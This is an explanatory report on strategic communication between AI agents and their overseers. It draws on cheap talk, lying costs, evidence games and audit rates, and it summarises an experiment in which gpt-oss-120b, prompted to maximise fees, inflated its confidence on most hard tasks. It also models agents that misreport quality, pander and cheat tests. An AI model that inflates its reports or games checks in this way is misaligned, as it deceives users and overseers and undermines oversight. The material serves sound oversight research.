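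A comparison can also convey information only if the agent is willing to make it. If a release ships only when its weakest module is good enough, naming the better of two modules lowers the overseer's expectation of the weaker one's quality from 1/2 to 1/3, so the agent would rather say nothing. An informative equilibrium still exists, but Wolitzky doubts that it is reasonable, because it does not let the sender stay silent. The agent is willing to compare if it offers two alternative patches and the overseer will merge at most one. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh with the same structure, naming the better option raises the chance of acceptance from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

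### Asking which module most needs review

An overseer with time to review only one module out of ten could use this result. If the overseer asks whether any module needs review, an approval-seeking agent will always say no. The overseer should instead ask which module needs review most, because the agent then has to name one, and it gains as much approval on the other nine as it loses on that one.

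But the agent can gain by misreporting which module is worse if the overseer reviews that module before deciding on approval. Suppose the two modules have quality 0.3 and 0.8. If the agent is honest, the overseer finds 0.3 and infers that the other module lies between 0.3 and 1, so it gives them 0.3 and 0.65. If the agent names the better module instead, the overseer finds 0.8 and infers that the other is better still, so it gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The overseer can remove this incentive by basing approval on the ranking alone and using the review only to repair the code, but it must then stick to that approval even when the review finds something bad.

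A ranking can also mislead when the overseer can reject every option. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent that agrees with the decision-maker about which option is better but gets nothing if the decision-maker turns down both. Suppose the first of two fixes is worth 1 or 7, the second is worth 4 or 6, and the existing code is worth 5.2. If the agent always recommended the better fix, the overseer would accept the first whenever the agent recommended it, because it would have to be worth 7. But the overseer would keep the existing code if the agent recommended the second, which would be worth only 5 on average. An agent whose fixes are worth 1 and 4 would then do better to recommend the first, because the overseer would accept it in the belief that it was worth 7.

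In equilibrium, such an agent recommends the worse fix one time in three. This makes a recommendation of the second fix slightly more convincing, and the overseer accepts it a quarter of the time. If the existing code is worth more than 5.5, the overseer accepts nothing. The agent favors whichever option looks best when the agent ranks it first, which here is the fix with the lower average value. An overseer who is hard to satisfy should therefore expect its agents to recommend ambitious rewrites more often than those rewrites deserve.

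### Weakening the self-serving claim

Cheap talk can also be informative on a single question if the overseer sometimes has two equally good responses. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) analyzed senders whose aims are known and don't depend on the truth, and found that such a sender "gains credibility by degrading self-serving information." Their example, a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, is easy to adapt to a coding agent.

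Suppose an agent can recommend a small patch or a large rewrite to an overseer. Exactly one of the two changes is sound, and each is equally likely to be. The agent's payoff is 2 if the overseer accepts the rewrite, 1 if it accepts the patch and 0 if it accepts neither, regardless of which is sound. The overseer accepts a change only if it is at least 75 percent confident that the change is sound. If the overseer trusted every recommendation, the agent would always recommend the rewrite, and the recommendation would give no information about which change is sound.

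There is an equilibrium in which the agent recommends the rewrite every time the rewrite is sound and one time in three when the patch is sound. Its recommendation of the rewrite is then right exactly 75 percent of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. The overseer accepts half the time, so recommending the rewrite is worth 1 to the agent on average. Recommending the patch is also worth 1, because that recommendation is always right and always accepted. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the claim that serves the agent least is the most informative. The overseer's part is awkward, however, because it has to accept recommended rewrites at random, exactly half the time.

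### When the agent is only indifferent

In these equilibria the agent is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a very small preference can determine what it says. If the agent cares 1 percent more about the first of its two modules, it will always call that one better. An overseer who knew about the 1 percent could adjust for it by tilting the line, but one who is unsure of the agent's exact preferences cannot.

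Barton showed that, in general, no informative equilibrium of this kind survives if the sender has slight private preferences unrelated to the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider less uncertainty, so they find that talk can still be informative if there are more issues than possible types of sender, or if one type is much more likely than the rest. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), some of these equilibria fail when the receiver has even a little private information, as an overseer would if it had glanced at the code.

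A sender that cares slightly about the truth can restore communication. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* that, with two possible states, the sender's best outcome survives some small changes of this kind to its preferences, provided that the receiver knows those preferences. Barton found that concern for the receiver, or a mild dislike of lying, also helps when there are two states but can fail to help when there are more. In one of his examples, a salesperson who cares a little about the customer communicates less than one who doesn't care at all, because persuading the customer requires exposing them to the risk of a costly mistake, which the caring salesperson won't do.

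The rewrite example requires an agent that knows the patch is the sound change to recommend the rewrite one time in three, which conflicts with a dislike of lying. Ranking modules requires no false statements, and an agent with even a slight preference for honesty would rank them truthfully, as long as that preference outweighs any private favoritism among the modules.

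## When lying is costly or reputation is at stake

When an agent can gain by lying, its report depends on how strong its reasons are not to lie. Making a false report plausible may take effort, an audit may expose the lie and lead to a penalty, or the agent may dislike lying. The agent may also lose the overseer's trust, and with it future work.

### Inflation that the overseer can subtract

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied senders for whom each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. In a simple case, an agent with work of quality q reports a number m, receives approval a, and ends up with

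a − (k/2)(m − q)²

The number k measures how costly lying is. Suppose for now that quality has no upper or lower limit, and that the overseer subtracts 1/k from every report. Raising the report always gains the agent the same amount of approval, but the extra cost, k(m − q), grows with the size of the lie. The agent stops where the two are equal:

k(m − q) = 1, so m = q + 1/k

Every agent inflates its report by 1/k and the overseer subtracts the same amount, so the overseer loses no information. If k is 10, an agent with quality 0.5 reports 0.6 and gets approval of 0.5. Unlike in cheap talk, the agent has no reason to inflate further to offset the subtraction, because it would lose more from the extra lie than it would gain.

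Inflating its report gains the agent nothing and lowers its payoff by 1/(2k), or 0.05 in this example. But a single agent can't profitably stop, because an overseer who expects inflation would read an honest report of 0.5 as 0.4. The loss is greater when lying is easier. If k is 2, each agent inflates by 0.5 and loses 0.25.

The overseer has to know k to subtract the right amount. Suppose half of all agents have a k of 10 and inflate by 0.1, and the other half have a k of 5 and inflate by 0.2. If the overseer can't tell them apart and quality varies over a wide range, the best it can do is subtract 0.15. It then undervalues the agents with the higher k by 0.05 and overvalues the others by the same amount.

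Overseers who take reports literally fare worse than those who discount them. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) considers a sender who wants approval to exceed the truth by b and faces no penalty for lying, but whose receiver may be naive and believe every report. If the reporting scale has no limit, the sender inflates by b divided by the probability that the receiver is naive. If b is 0.05 and one overseer in ten is naive, every agent claims 0.5 too much. Sophisticated overseers subtract the full 0.5, but naive ones give far more approval than even the agent wanted, which keeps it from inflating its claims further.

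The agent inflates its claims more when fewer overseers are naive. If only one in twenty is naive, it overstates by 1.0. Teaching most overseers to discount an agent's claims can therefore leave the rest more misled.

### Why the top reports run together

In the coding example, neither quality nor a reported probability can exceed 1, so agents whose work is nearly perfect have little room to inflate their reports. Kartik proved that some of these agents must send the same report even though their work differs in quality, however costly lying is.

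With k at 10, an agent with worthless work reports 0 because there is no worse agent it needs to distinguish itself from. Inflation rises quickly with quality to nearly 0.1. Up to a quality of about 0.84, each report still reveals the agent's quality exactly. Every agent above that reports 1 and gets approval of 0.92, the group's average quality. An agent at the cutoff is indifferent between reporting 0.94, which brings approval of 0.84, and reporting 1, a larger lie that brings approval of 0.92.

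The table applies Kartik's conditions to this example.

| Cost of lying, k | Quality above which all agents report 1 | Approval for a report of 1 | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |

When k is 1 or less, every agent claims perfection and the overseer learns nothing, as with cheap talk. As k grows, reports approach the truth and the outcome approaches full disclosure, as with hard evidence. This can still hold when agents can stay silent at no cost, provided that the overseer is skeptical of silence.

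Even moderate lying costs can make asking the agent for a report better than letting it decide. With cheap talk, if the agent's bias is fixed and small enough for its messages to convey anything, the overseer does better to grant whatever approval the agent chooses. Kartik added a cost of lying to that game and calculated that asking for a report is better, at any bias, once a lie costs the agent at least a quarter as much as missing its preferred approval by the same distance.

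### The Confidence Game

An overseer that doesn't know how much lying costs the agent may try to learn from the agent's record how honest it is. According to Kartik and colleagues, Joel Sobel built the first full model of this kind. In it, a sender whose interests are opposed to the receiver's tells the truth early on to gain credibility, then exploits that credibility later.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that reports how confident it is. A user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5 and be sure of success, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones, and only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard. Delegating is better for the user if the chance of success is above 60 percent, so she wants to delegate the easy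 tasks and do the hard ones herself. The agent earns its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most in fees. She also doesn't know whether the agent is able or less able. 80 percent of tasks are easy for an able agent, and 20 percent are easy for a less able one. She sees an outcome only if she delegates. There are two rounds, and what she learns in the first affects whether she delegates in the second.

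Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would take high confidence as proof that the task was easy and attribute any failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation after failing. In the final round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it claims high confidence on every task if that claim leads the user to delegate.

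How much a strategic agent inflates in the first round depends on how secure its reputation is. If the user trusts it enough to keep delegating after a failure, it claims high confidence on every task, however much it cares about the future. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff earns the current fee but has an 85 percent chance of losing the next one. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the current round and 1 − δ the weight on the next. It bluffs on every hard task when

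δ > 0.85(1 − δ), that is, when δ is above 0.46

A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. It can't stop bluffing entirely, because the user would then put failures down to bad luck and bluffing would go unpunished. In one such equilibrium, the agent bluffs just often enough that a failure leaves the user unsure whether to trust it again. She forgives some failures: 61 percent if δ is 0.25, and 94 percent if δ is 0.05. Below the threshold of 0.46, greater patience changes how often the user forgives, but not how often the agent bluffs.

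Reporting low confidence can also protect an agent's reputation, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. An agent may therefore have a reason to report low confidence even on an easy task. But this helps the agent only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high report.

Let h be the share of honest agents. They report high on every easy task and never on a hard one. Let s be the rate at which strategic agents report high on easy tasks, and u their rate on hard ones. A high report is no better a sign than a low one only if

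h + (1 − h)s ≤ (1 − h)u, that is, u − s ≥ h/(1 − h)

The difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so h can't exceed one half. If a third of agents are honest, strategic agents must report high at least 50 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. In equilibrium, the user must believe that fewer than half of agents are honest, whatever the fee or the value of the task. In this model, an overseer who believes that most agents are honest need not worry that an agent is reporting low confidence to hide its ability.

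### A language model plays the agent

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. In the prompt, they described the game, gave the model's exact chance of success as 0.85 or 0.15, and asked for whichever report would maximize its fees over the two rounds. They also told the model that it was able and "STRATEGIC", and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. Before choosing, the model had to write down an estimate of each report's payoff in each round.

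The researchers tested 25 combinations of user beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability at each of four values of δ. In each of these 100 situations, they asked the model 20 times about an easy task and 20 times about a hard one, and got 3,999 valid answers out of 4,000. The model claimed high confidence in 56 percent of its answers about hard tasks, despite having information that it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances on easy tasks, claiming high confidence in 98 percent of those answers.

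The table compares how often the model bluffed on hard tasks with the equilibrium rates. The equilibrium rates for fragile trust are averages over nine combinations of beliefs.

| Weight on the current round, δ | Secure trust: model | Secure trust: equilibrium | Fragile trust: model | Fragile trust: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
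| 0.45 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The model bluffed more when δ rose past the threshold, as the theory predicts for fragile trust, but it also bluffed more where its reputation was secure. It seems to have misjudged the user. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68 percent on average, and when a future fee was guaranteed, it expected less than half of that fee. Its choices were consistent with these mistaken estimates: when they favored one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time.

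For patient agents with fragile trust, the model's average rate is close to the equilibrium average partly by coincidence. Across the nine combinations of beliefs, the equilibrium rate ranges from 14 to 93 percent, while the model's rate barely changed.

The model readily exploits a confidence report when told to pursue fees, but the 56 percent doesn't measure how often it would bluff unprompted, because the prompt cast it as strategic. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. In four other versions with reported rates, the model bluffed on 62 to 86 percent of hard tasks.

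In a further test, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its chance of being correct. It answered once outside the game and once inside it, for 1,088 pairs of answers. In the game, its average confidence rose from 82 to 86 percent while its accuracy fell from 73 to 67 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, and about two thirds of that increase came from the drop in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain.

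The model's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. When asked plainly, it was on average 28.5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. In the game, the difference was 13.9 points. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0, much like the bunching at the top of the scale in Kartik's model. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time if asked plainly and 74 percent of the time in the game.

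### What the inflated reports cost the user

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would hurt the user. An honest agent benefits her because she can delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself. If she takes every report at face value, the model's reporting eliminates 68 percent of that benefit, averaged over the situations tested.

Seventy-one percent of this loss comes from information that no user can recover. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, and how common each kind of agent was, would still lose about 48 percent of the gain. Suppose only one task in five is easy for the agent and it reports at the model's average rates. After a high report, the agent has a 36 percent chance of success, so a well-informed user does every task herself. She avoids the agent's failures, but she can no longer pick out the tasks that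 are easy for it.

No person played the game, so these figures come from the model's first-round answers and a mathematical user. The researchers assumed that strategic agents always inflate in the second round, where about two thirds of the face-value user's loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When they tested the second assumption in 20 of the situations, less able agents bluffed 11 percentage points less often, so the true loss is probably somewhat smaller.

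The averages include honest agents too. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed every report would be better off without an agent if fewer than 64 percent of agents were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36 percent of the gain.

### Why scoring accuracy does not make reports honest

The agent in the Confidence Game earns its fee whether or not its report is accurate, so an obvious remedy is to pay it for accuracy. A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probability it reported and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports exactly the probability it believes.

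Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, studied an agent that receives such a score but also gains from approval. Suppose the agent believes it will succeed with probability p and reports r. Under a common rule, the Brier score, misreporting costs it (r − p)² on average. If a(r) is the probability that the overseer approves after a report of r, and v is what approval is worth to the agent relative to accuracy, the agent maximizes

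v · a(r) − (r − p)²

Here the scoring rule creates the cost of lying. The first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing, because the square of a small number is tiny. But if the chance of approval is rising at that point, the same step brings a gain in proportion to its size. The agent therefore inflates its report wherever a smooth approval rule slopes upward. Where the rule is smooth, the best report satisfies

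r = p + v · a′(r)/2

where a′(r) is the slope of the approval rule. A larger reward for accuracy lowers v and shrinks the inflation but never removes it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove this for every strictly proper score that meets mild technical conditions, and they credit the core of the result to earlier work by Craig Boutilier. The only approval rules that keep every agent honest are those that ignore the report, and these can't separate good agents from bad ones.

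They add that the overseer's best approval rule causes the distortion in reports. Suppose the overseer wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 0.4, and that v is 0.09. If it approved each agent with probability equal to the agent's report, nearly every agent would inflate its report by 0.045, which the overseer could easily subtract. But an agent with a 20 percent chance of success would be approved about a quarter of the time, and one with an 80 percent chance would sometimes be turned down. To separate agents above 0.4 from those below it, the probability of approval has to rise much more sharply somewhere on the scale, and reports become more distorted there.

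### A threshold above the true standard

A sharp threshold lets the overseer make the right decisions even though some reports are false. In the same example, suppose the overseer approves every report of 0.7 or more and rejects the rest. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, so the agent is willing to inflate its report by up to 0.3, the square root of 0.09. Agents whose chance of success is 0.4 or more report at least 0.7 and get approval. Those below 0.4 would have to lie by more than 0.3, so they tell the truth and the overseer rejects them.

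The threshold has to exceed the true standard by the amount that the marginal agent is willing to inflate. An overseer who set it at the true standard of 0.4 would approve every agent with a chance above 0.1. The right threshold doesn't depend on how many agents are good or bad, so it is easier to set when the overseer knows little about them.

The right threshold depends on v. If the overseer sets it at 0.7 but v is 0.16, agents will inflate by up to 0.4, so the overseer will approve every agent with a chance above 0.3. If v is 0.04, it will reject good agents with chances between 0.4 and 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that v is a product of the agent's training, which an overseer may know only roughly.

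If v is above 0.36 in this example, no threshold works, because even agents below the true standard would gain by claiming certainty. The overseer can then approve claims of certainty only part of the time, which makes lying less attractive but also turns away some good agents. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it gives an unlimited penalty for a wrong claim of certainty, so a suitable threshold exists however much the agent values approval.

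The approval rule can be continuous, as long as it rises steeply enough. In the example, the chance of approval can climb in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. A perfectly smooth rule does slightly worse because it has to level off as it reaches full approval. Near that point, inflating the report further gains an agent almost nothing, so some good agents stop just short of full approval and risk rejection. The overseer can make this error as small as it likes by making the rule level off more sharply.

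The threshold doesn't help anyone else who reads the number, because agents with chances anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 all report 0.7. This is harmless if the overseer only needs to approve or reject, but not if a doctor uses the number to decide which patient to see first.

### Asking an agent how sure it is

As with cheap talk, an overseer who asks an agent how sure it is should usually give more weight to doubt than to confidence. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent reports at the average rates in the first language-model experiment. When the agent reports low confidence, the task is hard 96 percent of the time, so the overseer can safely act on its doubt. When it reports high confidence, the chance of success is 59.6 percent, just under the 60 percent at which she should delegate, so its confidence alone isn't a sufficient reason to delegate.

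Reputation offers little protection against an agent that exists only for one task, because the agent has no later tasks in which a lie could count against it. A company that wants people to keep using its models does have a reputation to protect, but this restrains the agent only if the company's training or instructions make the agent act on that interest.

The overseer can use past results to correct for inflated confidence. If answers reported with 90 percent confidence have been right 74 percent of the time, it can treat the next such report as 74 percent. Detecting inflation half as large takes about four times as many outcomes. This correction cannot distinguish between agents that all report the same number. When they all report the highest confidence, the overseer needs other evidence, such as a test that only sound work would pass.

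The overseer may also get a better answer by asking the agent when nothing depends on its reply. The model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about twice as well when the model was asked outside the game. But if the overseer uses those replies to decide what to approve, an agent that learns this has the same reason to inflate them.

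## Rules the overseer sets in advance

An agent that expects the overseer to act on its answer chooses the answer with that in mind. So far in this report, the overseer has decided how to respond only after hearing from the agent. It can instead commit, which means setting a rule in advance and keeping to it even if another response would look better afterwards. A company can do this by publishing a policy that it would be embarrassed to break, or by having a program apply the rule without human discretion.

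An example adapted from *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows that an overseer can gain a lot by committing to a rule in advance. Six agents in ten know of a bug in their code and can prove it with a failing test. The other four have sound code but cannot prove that it has no bugs. The overseer can merge the code, send it for repair or discard it, and every agent likes merging best and discarding least. The overseer gains 1 if it merges sound code or sends buggy code for repair, loses 1 if it merges buggy code or sends sound code for repair, and gets 0 if it discards the code.

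Suppose the overseer commits to repairing code with a proven bug and discarding code whose agent says nothing. Every agent whose code has a bug then proves it, because it prefers repair to having the code discarded, and the overseer's average payoff is 0.6. But only agents with sound code now stay silent, so the overseer would rather merge their code than discard it. If agents expected it to do so, those with buggy code would stay silent too. Without commitment, the overseer can do no better than send everything for repair, for an average payoff of 0.2.

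### Who can pass for whom

Economists call a rule of this kind a mechanism, and the search for the best one mechanism design. The revelation principle narrows the search to rules that ask the agent for the truth and make the truth its best answer, because these rules can achieve whatever any other rule can. Such a rule gives an honest agent what it would have received by lying under the old rule. If agents with work of quality 0.3 always report 0.5 and receive 0.4, a new rule can give 0.4 to agents that report 0.3.

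The usual proof of the revelation principle assumes that any agent can make any claim. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the principle still holds if the claims an agent can make depend on the truth. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, summarize the condition as requiring that each type of agent can tell the truth about itself and that, if type A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

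To see how the principle can fail, suppose work is poor, fair or good, and the overseer's check catches an exaggeration of two grades but not of one. Poor work can then pass for fair, and fair work for good, but poor work can't pass for good. The overseer wants to approve only fair and good work. To do this with honest reports, it would have to approve reports of "fair", but then agents with poor work would also report "fair". It can get what it wants by approving only reports of "good", because only agents with poor work would be caught reporting "good". This rule works only because agents with fair work lie, much like the rule for confidence reports that sets the approval threshold above the true standard.

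Hard evidence that an agent can withhold but not fake satisfies the condition, because if agent A holds all of agent B's evidence and B holds all of agent C's, then A holds all of C's. An overseer that relies on such evidence can therefore limit its search to rules under which an agent does best by being honest.

### When commitment gains nothing

Hart and colleagues (2017) study evidence games, a large class of disclosure games in which the agent holds some pieces of evidence, can show all or part of them, and always wants a higher reward. In these games, an overseer that responds sensibly after the agent discloses its evidence does as well as one that can commit to a rule in advance.

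In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a pay rule in advance, professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 50 to everyone who shows nothing.

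The dean could promise a better salary to professors who reveal bad news, but they would reveal it only if he paid them at least as much as professors who stay silent. He wants to pay them less, so the information would be of no use to him on those terms. His best policy is to pay both groups 50, the same salary he pays without any promise.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) gives the general reason. In a group of agents that the overseer cannot tell apart in equilibrium, an agent better than the group's average would want to stand out. It must therefore lack the evidence to do so, and a promise can't supply that evidence. An agent worse than average may have evidence that sets it apart, and a promised reward could persuade the agent to disclose it. But the overseer wants that evidence so that it can give the agent less, and the reward would defeat that purpose.

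The result applies to the agent whose test environment may have crashed, so the overseer could not reduce its loss by announcing any schedule of approval. A more reliable test environment or a tamper-proof log could reduce the loss, because either would change what agents can prove.

Hart and colleagues also conclude that a court's promise to ignore a defendant's silence can only make its verdict less accurate, because the best rule in an evidence game treats silence as a skeptical receiver would. Courts in the United States may not treat a defendant's refusal to speak as a sign of guilt, whereas an English law of 1994 allows such inferences in some circumstances. An overseer that promised never to mark an agent down for missing evidence would similarly judge the agent less accurately.

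### Announcing a rule to coordinate expectations

Glazer and Rubinstein found that a listener who can only accept or reject doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance. The listener would be willing to follow any rule that minimizes their errors even after hearing the speaker. But there may be other equilibria, so the listener can still gain by announcing the rule.

Suppose each of five modules is equally likely to pass or fail a review, and the overseer wants to accept the code if at least three passed. The overseer has time to look at only two results, and the agent picks which two. If the overseer accepts any two passes, it accepts bad code in 10 of the 32 equally likely cases. It does better if it splits the modules into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only two passes from the same group. An agent with at least three passes always has such a pair, so the overseer never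 rejects good code, and it accepts bad code in only 4 cases.

The overseer has no reason to depart from this rule later. An agent that shows passes from different groups evidently has no pair from the same group, so it has only two passes. But accepting any two passes is also an equilibrium, and an agent that isn't told the rule in advance cannot know which rule the overseer will use.

### What the equivalence depends on

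The bug example at the start breaks one of the conditions that Hart and colleagues set. They require that the overseer's payoff rise to a single peak and then fall as the response becomes more favorable to the agent. For sound code, the overseer gets 0 from discarding it, −1 from repairing it, which is more favorable to the agent, and 1 from merging it, which is the most favorable. The payoff falls before it rises, so the overseer can use the threat of discarding code to extract evidence from agents whose code has bugs.

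The aims of the agents matter too. In another version of the dean's problem, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad news and are worth 30. This time those with bad news want a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, everyone gets 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for silence, professors with bad news end up 20 away from 50 either way, so they are willing to reveal it. The dean's average squared error falls from 225 to 50, but he must keep paying 70 to professors he knows are worth 60.

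Ben-Porath and colleagues show that commitment does not become useful just because agents want opposite things. For instance, some agents may want a task and others may want to avoid it, as long as the two groups rank the options in exactly reverse order. This covers the earlier case in which half of the agents wanted high approval and half wanted low.

Both papers also assume that the overseer uses evidence only to choose its response. But an overseer of code can also use evidence of a bug to fix it. In the earlier example where nobody could prove that sound work was sound, half of all agents knew of a bug but stayed silent, because reporting it would have cut their approval from 0.5 to 0.2. If the overseer commits to giving them 0.5 even when they report the bug, they lose nothing by reporting it. Approval is no less accurate than before, and the overseer can now fix the code.

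Leniency also helps when agents dislike hiding things. In an experiment also titled *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay found that human evaluators who could commit in advance judged the other player more accurately, contrary to the theory that commitment has no value. They attribute this to aversion to lying, which leads some people to reveal bad news even when it lowers their pay.

In the first dean's problem, suppose a professor would give up as much as 10 in salary to avoid concealing bad news. A dean who cannot commit pays 30 for bad news and at least 50 for silence, so the professor gains at least 20 by concealing bad news and does so. If the dean commits to paying about 43 for bad news and 53 for silence, the professor reveals it, and the average squared error on these two groups falls from 200 to 89. An overseer of AI agents might gain in the same way by promising mild treatment. About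 half of the agents that cheated on a faulty test mentioned the conflict in their reports anyway, and such a promise might persuade more of them to do so.

### One check for two claims

Sometimes the overseer can gather evidence itself but has time to gather only some of it. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who hears a claim about two facts and can check at most one.

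Suppose an agent has placed a database and its backup on three servers arranged in a ring. The arrangement is sound if the backup is on the next server along and flawed if both copies are on the same server. These six arrangements are equally likely. If the agent can predict which copy the overseer will check after each claim, the overseer misjudges two of the six arrangements even with the best rule. The overseer does better to ask where both copies are and then toss a coin to choose which to check. Agents with sound arrangements always pass. An agent with a flawed one must lie about one of the two locations, and the check exposes the lie half the time, so the overseer is wrong in a quarter of cases.

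The coin makes the agent's statement informative about the copy that the overseer never checks. In this model checking uses no resources, and the overseer again does not need to commit to a rule in advance, but it would need to if checking used resources.

### How often to audit

Suppose a false report raises an agent's payoff by 0.4, and that an audit which exposes the lie costs the agent 2. If the agent keeps the 0.4 even when caught, lying does not pay when the probability of an audit, p, satisfies

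2p ≥ 0.4, so p ≥ 0.2

Checking one report in five at random is therefore enough. If the overseer audits before granting approval, a liar who is caught also loses the 0.4, so checking one report in six is enough by the earlier formula, V / (V + L).

This calculation assumes that an audit always detects a lie. If audits detect only half of lies, the overseer has to check two reports in five. If they detect fewer than one lie in five, even checking every report would not be enough. The agent must also know roughly how often audits happen and respond to the risk. In the trading experiment, GPT-4.1 showed little sign of responding to it.

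The size of the penalty is harder to guarantee. An agent that exists for one task may have nothing to lose except approval for that task. If the overseer can only take back the 0.4, a lying agent gains whenever it escapes an audit, so the overseer must check every report to remove the incentive to lie. Very large penalties make false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 20, auditing one report in fifty would deter lying, but an honest agent would lose 20 from a single false alarm.

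The overseer also has to keep auditing after the lying has stopped. Auditing true reports wastes money, but if the audits end, agents have a reason to lie again. Suppose an audit costs the overseer 0.05 and catching a lie saves it 0.5. If the overseer doesn't commit to an audit rate in advance, one report in ten is false in equilibrium, because at that rate an audit saves as much on average as it costs. The overseer then loses an average of 0.05 per report. If it commits to checking one report in five whatever happens, agents tell the truth and it loses only 0.01 per report.

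Ben-Porath and colleagues show that solving a related evidence game gives the best rule for some problems with costly checks. They caution that their other results, including the one about commitment, do not necessarily apply to these problems.

### Letting the agent decide

An overseer that can't check anything can still commit to accepting any decision the agent makes within set limits. Bengt Holmström began the formal study of such delegation in the late 1970s. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in the standard example, delegation serves the overseer better than cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey any information at all.

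Take the agent with a bias of 0.12 again. The best cheap talk divides quality into intervals of lengths 0.26 and 0.74. An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12 to the overseer's expected loss, so the total is

(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 ≈ 0.035

If the agent may choose any level, it chooses q + 0.12 and the overseer's loss is always

b² = 0.12² = 0.0144

The overseer can do better with a cap. The cap changes the outcome only for agents that would like to exceed it, so it should equal the average quality of those agents. With a cap of ā, they are the agents with quality between ā − b and 1. The cap equals their average when

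ā = (ā − b + 1)/2, so ā = 1 − b

Here the cap is 0.88. Agents with quality below 0.76 still choose q + 0.12. For the others, the error ranges evenly from 0.12 too high to 0.12 too low, which adds 2b³/3 to the expected loss:

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3 ≈ 0.0121

The table gives the overseer's expected loss at several levels of bias.

| Bias | Best cheap talk | Agent decides freely | Agent decides under a cap of 1 − b |
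|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Letting the agent choose freely is worse than ignoring it once the bias exceeds about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. Capping the agent's choice remains useful until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5 and every agent chooses it, so the result is the same as if the overseer had set approval itself.

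Delegation works because the agent cares about the truth to some degree. An agent that always wants more approval would choose the cap whatever the quality of its work. Hard evidence is better for the overseer than delegation, since it could reduce the overseer's loss to zero. Asking for a report can also be better than delegation when lying has a downside for the agent.

The overseer must not correct the agent's choice. When the agent chooses 0.62, the overseer knows that quality is 0.5 and would like to reduce approval to 0.5. If the agent expected this, it would ask for more, and its choice would become cheap talk again. The cap of 0.88 is the only choice the overseer would not want to change, because quality averages 0.88 when the agent chooses it.

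### Agents of unknown aims and abilities

If the overseer knew the bias and could charge the agent for higher approval, it would not need a cap. With a charge of 2b per unit, the agent maximizes

−(a − q − b)² − 2ba

which is largest at a = q. At a bias of 0.12, a charge of 0.24 per unit makes the agent choose exactly what the overseer wants. But if the bias is really 0.2, the same charge leaves 0.08 of it uncorrected.

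An overseer seldom knows an AI agent's bias or abilities so precisely. Bergemann and colleagues treat both as private information in a September 2026 paper. An agent's type consists of what it wants, which actions it can take, what it believes and how much it can find out. The overseer commits to a mechanism, and the agent sends a report. The mechanism uses the report to set instructions and a schedule of rewards, in which a reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibited action. The agent then privately learns something about the situation and acts.

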